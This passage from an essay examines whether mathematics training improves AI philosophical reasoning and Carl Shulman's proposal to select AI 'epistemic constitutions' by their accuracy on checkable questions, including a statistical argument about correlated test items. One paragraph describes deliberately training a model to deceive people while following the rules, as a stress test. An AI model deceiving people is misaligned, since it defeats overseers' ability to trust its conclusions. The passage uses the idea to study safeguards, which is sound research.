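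Training on mathematics might also give a model habits that are useful elsewhere, such as looking for counterexamples and abandoning an approach that leads to a contradiction. Claude Opus 4 made a logical mistake about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, which better reasoning might have prevented. But the hardest disagreements about Newcomb's problem or the moral importance of pigs don't seem to result from careless logic.

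The evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. Cooper and colleagues found that "thinking" modes, which they suspect developers train mainly on mathematics and code, made little difference to how well models judged philosophical critiques. But newer models judge critiques better than older ones, and developers greatly expanded training with verifiable rewards over the same period. They also changed many other things, so the improvement could have another cause.

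The best model in one subject may not be the best in another, even when answers in both can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September 2026, leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. This is a reason not to treat a high mathematics score as a measure of general reasoning, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on mathematics.

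A more direct experiment would train one copy of a model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and another on ordinary text, using the same amount of computation. Both copies would then rate critiques from Cooper and colleagues' dataset. Researchers could separate critiques that contain a logical mistake from those that depend on how compelling a comparison is, such as the one about people born without legs. If the copy trained on mathematics improved only at spotting logical mistakes, it would have learned something useful for philosophy, but not how to weigh disputed intuitions.

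### Selecting principles by their results

The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to choose between methods of reasoning. In a version described by Bentham's Bulldog, developers train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for forming beliefs. The constitutions might differ in whether they favor intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and in how much weight they give to a theory's simplicity over its fit with the data.

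Developers would test these systems on subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then put philosophical questions to the systems that did best. They would not need philosophical labels, because they would select systems using only questions with known answers.

Shulman gives his own account in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He begins with rules that people already use to avoid mistakes. One is to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side. Another is for scientists to state their hypothesis before collecting data, so that they can't choose one afterwards to fit the results.

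Shulman argues that such rules can have large effects. He estimates that only about half the studies in prestigious journals give the same result when other researchers repeat them. In a newer format, Registered Reports, a journal commits to publishing a study based on its plan, before seeing the results. He says that repeating these studies gives the same result about as often as their statistics predict.

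To apply this to AI, developers would write each rule in ordinary language and have a model check whether another model's reasoning follows it, much as in constitutional AI. They would measure how different rules affect accuracy on questions with known answers, then keep a small and simple set, because a long enough list of rules could contain all the test answers.

Shulman would then train a model to deceive people while obeying the rules. If honest models could still get their conclusions accepted and the deceptive one consistently failed, developers would have good evidence that the rules prevent deception as well as careless mistakes. They could then apply the rules to harder topics, including philosophy.

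### How many independent tests are there?

Some checkable questions resemble philosophy more than others. Shulman suggests giving a system only the information available in 1900 and seeing whether it can anticipate quantum mechanics. The evidence at the time didn't settle the question, so the system would have to weigh incomplete considerations, as philosophers do, but we now know enough to judge its answer.

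But history provides few independent questions of this kind. If developers train a system on the correct answers about quantum mechanics, they also give it information about whether nuclear weapons are possible, so a later question about nuclear weapons is no longer a fair test. Shulman notes that facts about the romantic lives of millions of people provide many nearly independent tests, but these are much less like philosophy.

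We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, and its results on any two questions have a correlation of ρ. The standard error of its score is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}$$

With 1,000 independent questions and a score of 80%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. If ρ is only 0.05, it rises to about 9 points, the same as with 20 independent questions. A developer who then chose a constitution scoring 84% over one scoring 80% might be responding to chance, especially after trying dozens of constitutions.

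### Would the best scientific method also be best for ethics?

Shulman's plan assumes that the principles that work best on checkable questions also work best on questions that can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this could be false. Scientists often succeed by looking for the simplest theory that fits the data, but good moral reasoning might depend more on starting with the right intuitions.

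The test might also fail to distinguish constitutions that disagree only about ethics. Here is an invented example, using the hiker from the trolley problem:

| Principles | Checkable questions answered correctly | Verdict on pushing the hiker |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer simple theories, and reject any intuition that conflicts with them | 84% | Permissible |
| Prefer simple theories in science, but keep strong moral intuitions | 84% | Wrong |
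| Believe whichever expert sounds most confident | 71% | Depends on the expert |

The test rightly eliminates the third constitution but gives no reason to choose between the other two. Shulman's preference for a small set of rules might favour the first, which treats every subject alike. But a defender of rights would object that this preference comes from science, and that the two sides disagree partly about whether it also suits ethics.

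Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan brings us about as close to the right answers as we can get. If systems with excellent methods in other subjects can't do good philosophy, it is hard to see what else would assure us that a system had the right answers. A reader of the Forethought newsletter accepts that we can't expect assurance, but argues that we could still adjust for the ways ethics differs from checkable subjects.

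In response, Bentham's Bulldog suggested also testing the systems on philosophical questions where people are confident of the answer. This would eliminate a constitution that approved of torture for fun, but both 84% constitutions could pass. The reader replied that besides checking a method's past answers, we can ask whether its principles are plausible in themselves, and that we need some method for deciding which philosophical answers to label as right.

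That last problem would become urgent if a system with an excellent record rejected one of the confident answers. Another Forethought reader predicted that a superintelligence will deny that objective moral truths exist and that some philosophers will refuse to believe it. A developer who rejected every system that gave this answer would only be selecting systems that agreed with them. But if the developer always deferred to the system, they would have to accept whatever it said about torture.

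Even so, the plan could remove many ordinary mistakes from moral reasoning. Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of people neglecting the scale of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. Shulman observes that people once defended barring women from certain professions by claiming that women didn't want to enter them. If that had been true, the ban would have been unnecessary. A system that learned to notice such contradictions could reject the argument without first deciding which moral theory is correct.

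Shulman makes a fairly modest claim for the method. He thinks applying well-tested rules to difficult topics will be "better than the way that we do it naively", and probably much better. This could be true even if the rules left some moral disagreements unresolved.

Developers could test the central assumption by leaving out whole subjects. They would select constitutions using mathematics and physics, check whether the winners also did best in medicine, history and forecasting, then repeat the test with different subjects left out. The case for trusting a constitution on ethics would be stronger if it kept winning, including in subjects where people rely heavily on judgement, but trusting any one constitution would be hard to justify if each subject favoured a different one.

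Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the answers of several successful systems to reduce the influence of any one constitution's peculiarities. But these systems, like the graders on the escalating ladder, might share a bias. If selection on scientific questions had made them all favour simple theories, they might agree on utilitarianism only because it is simple.
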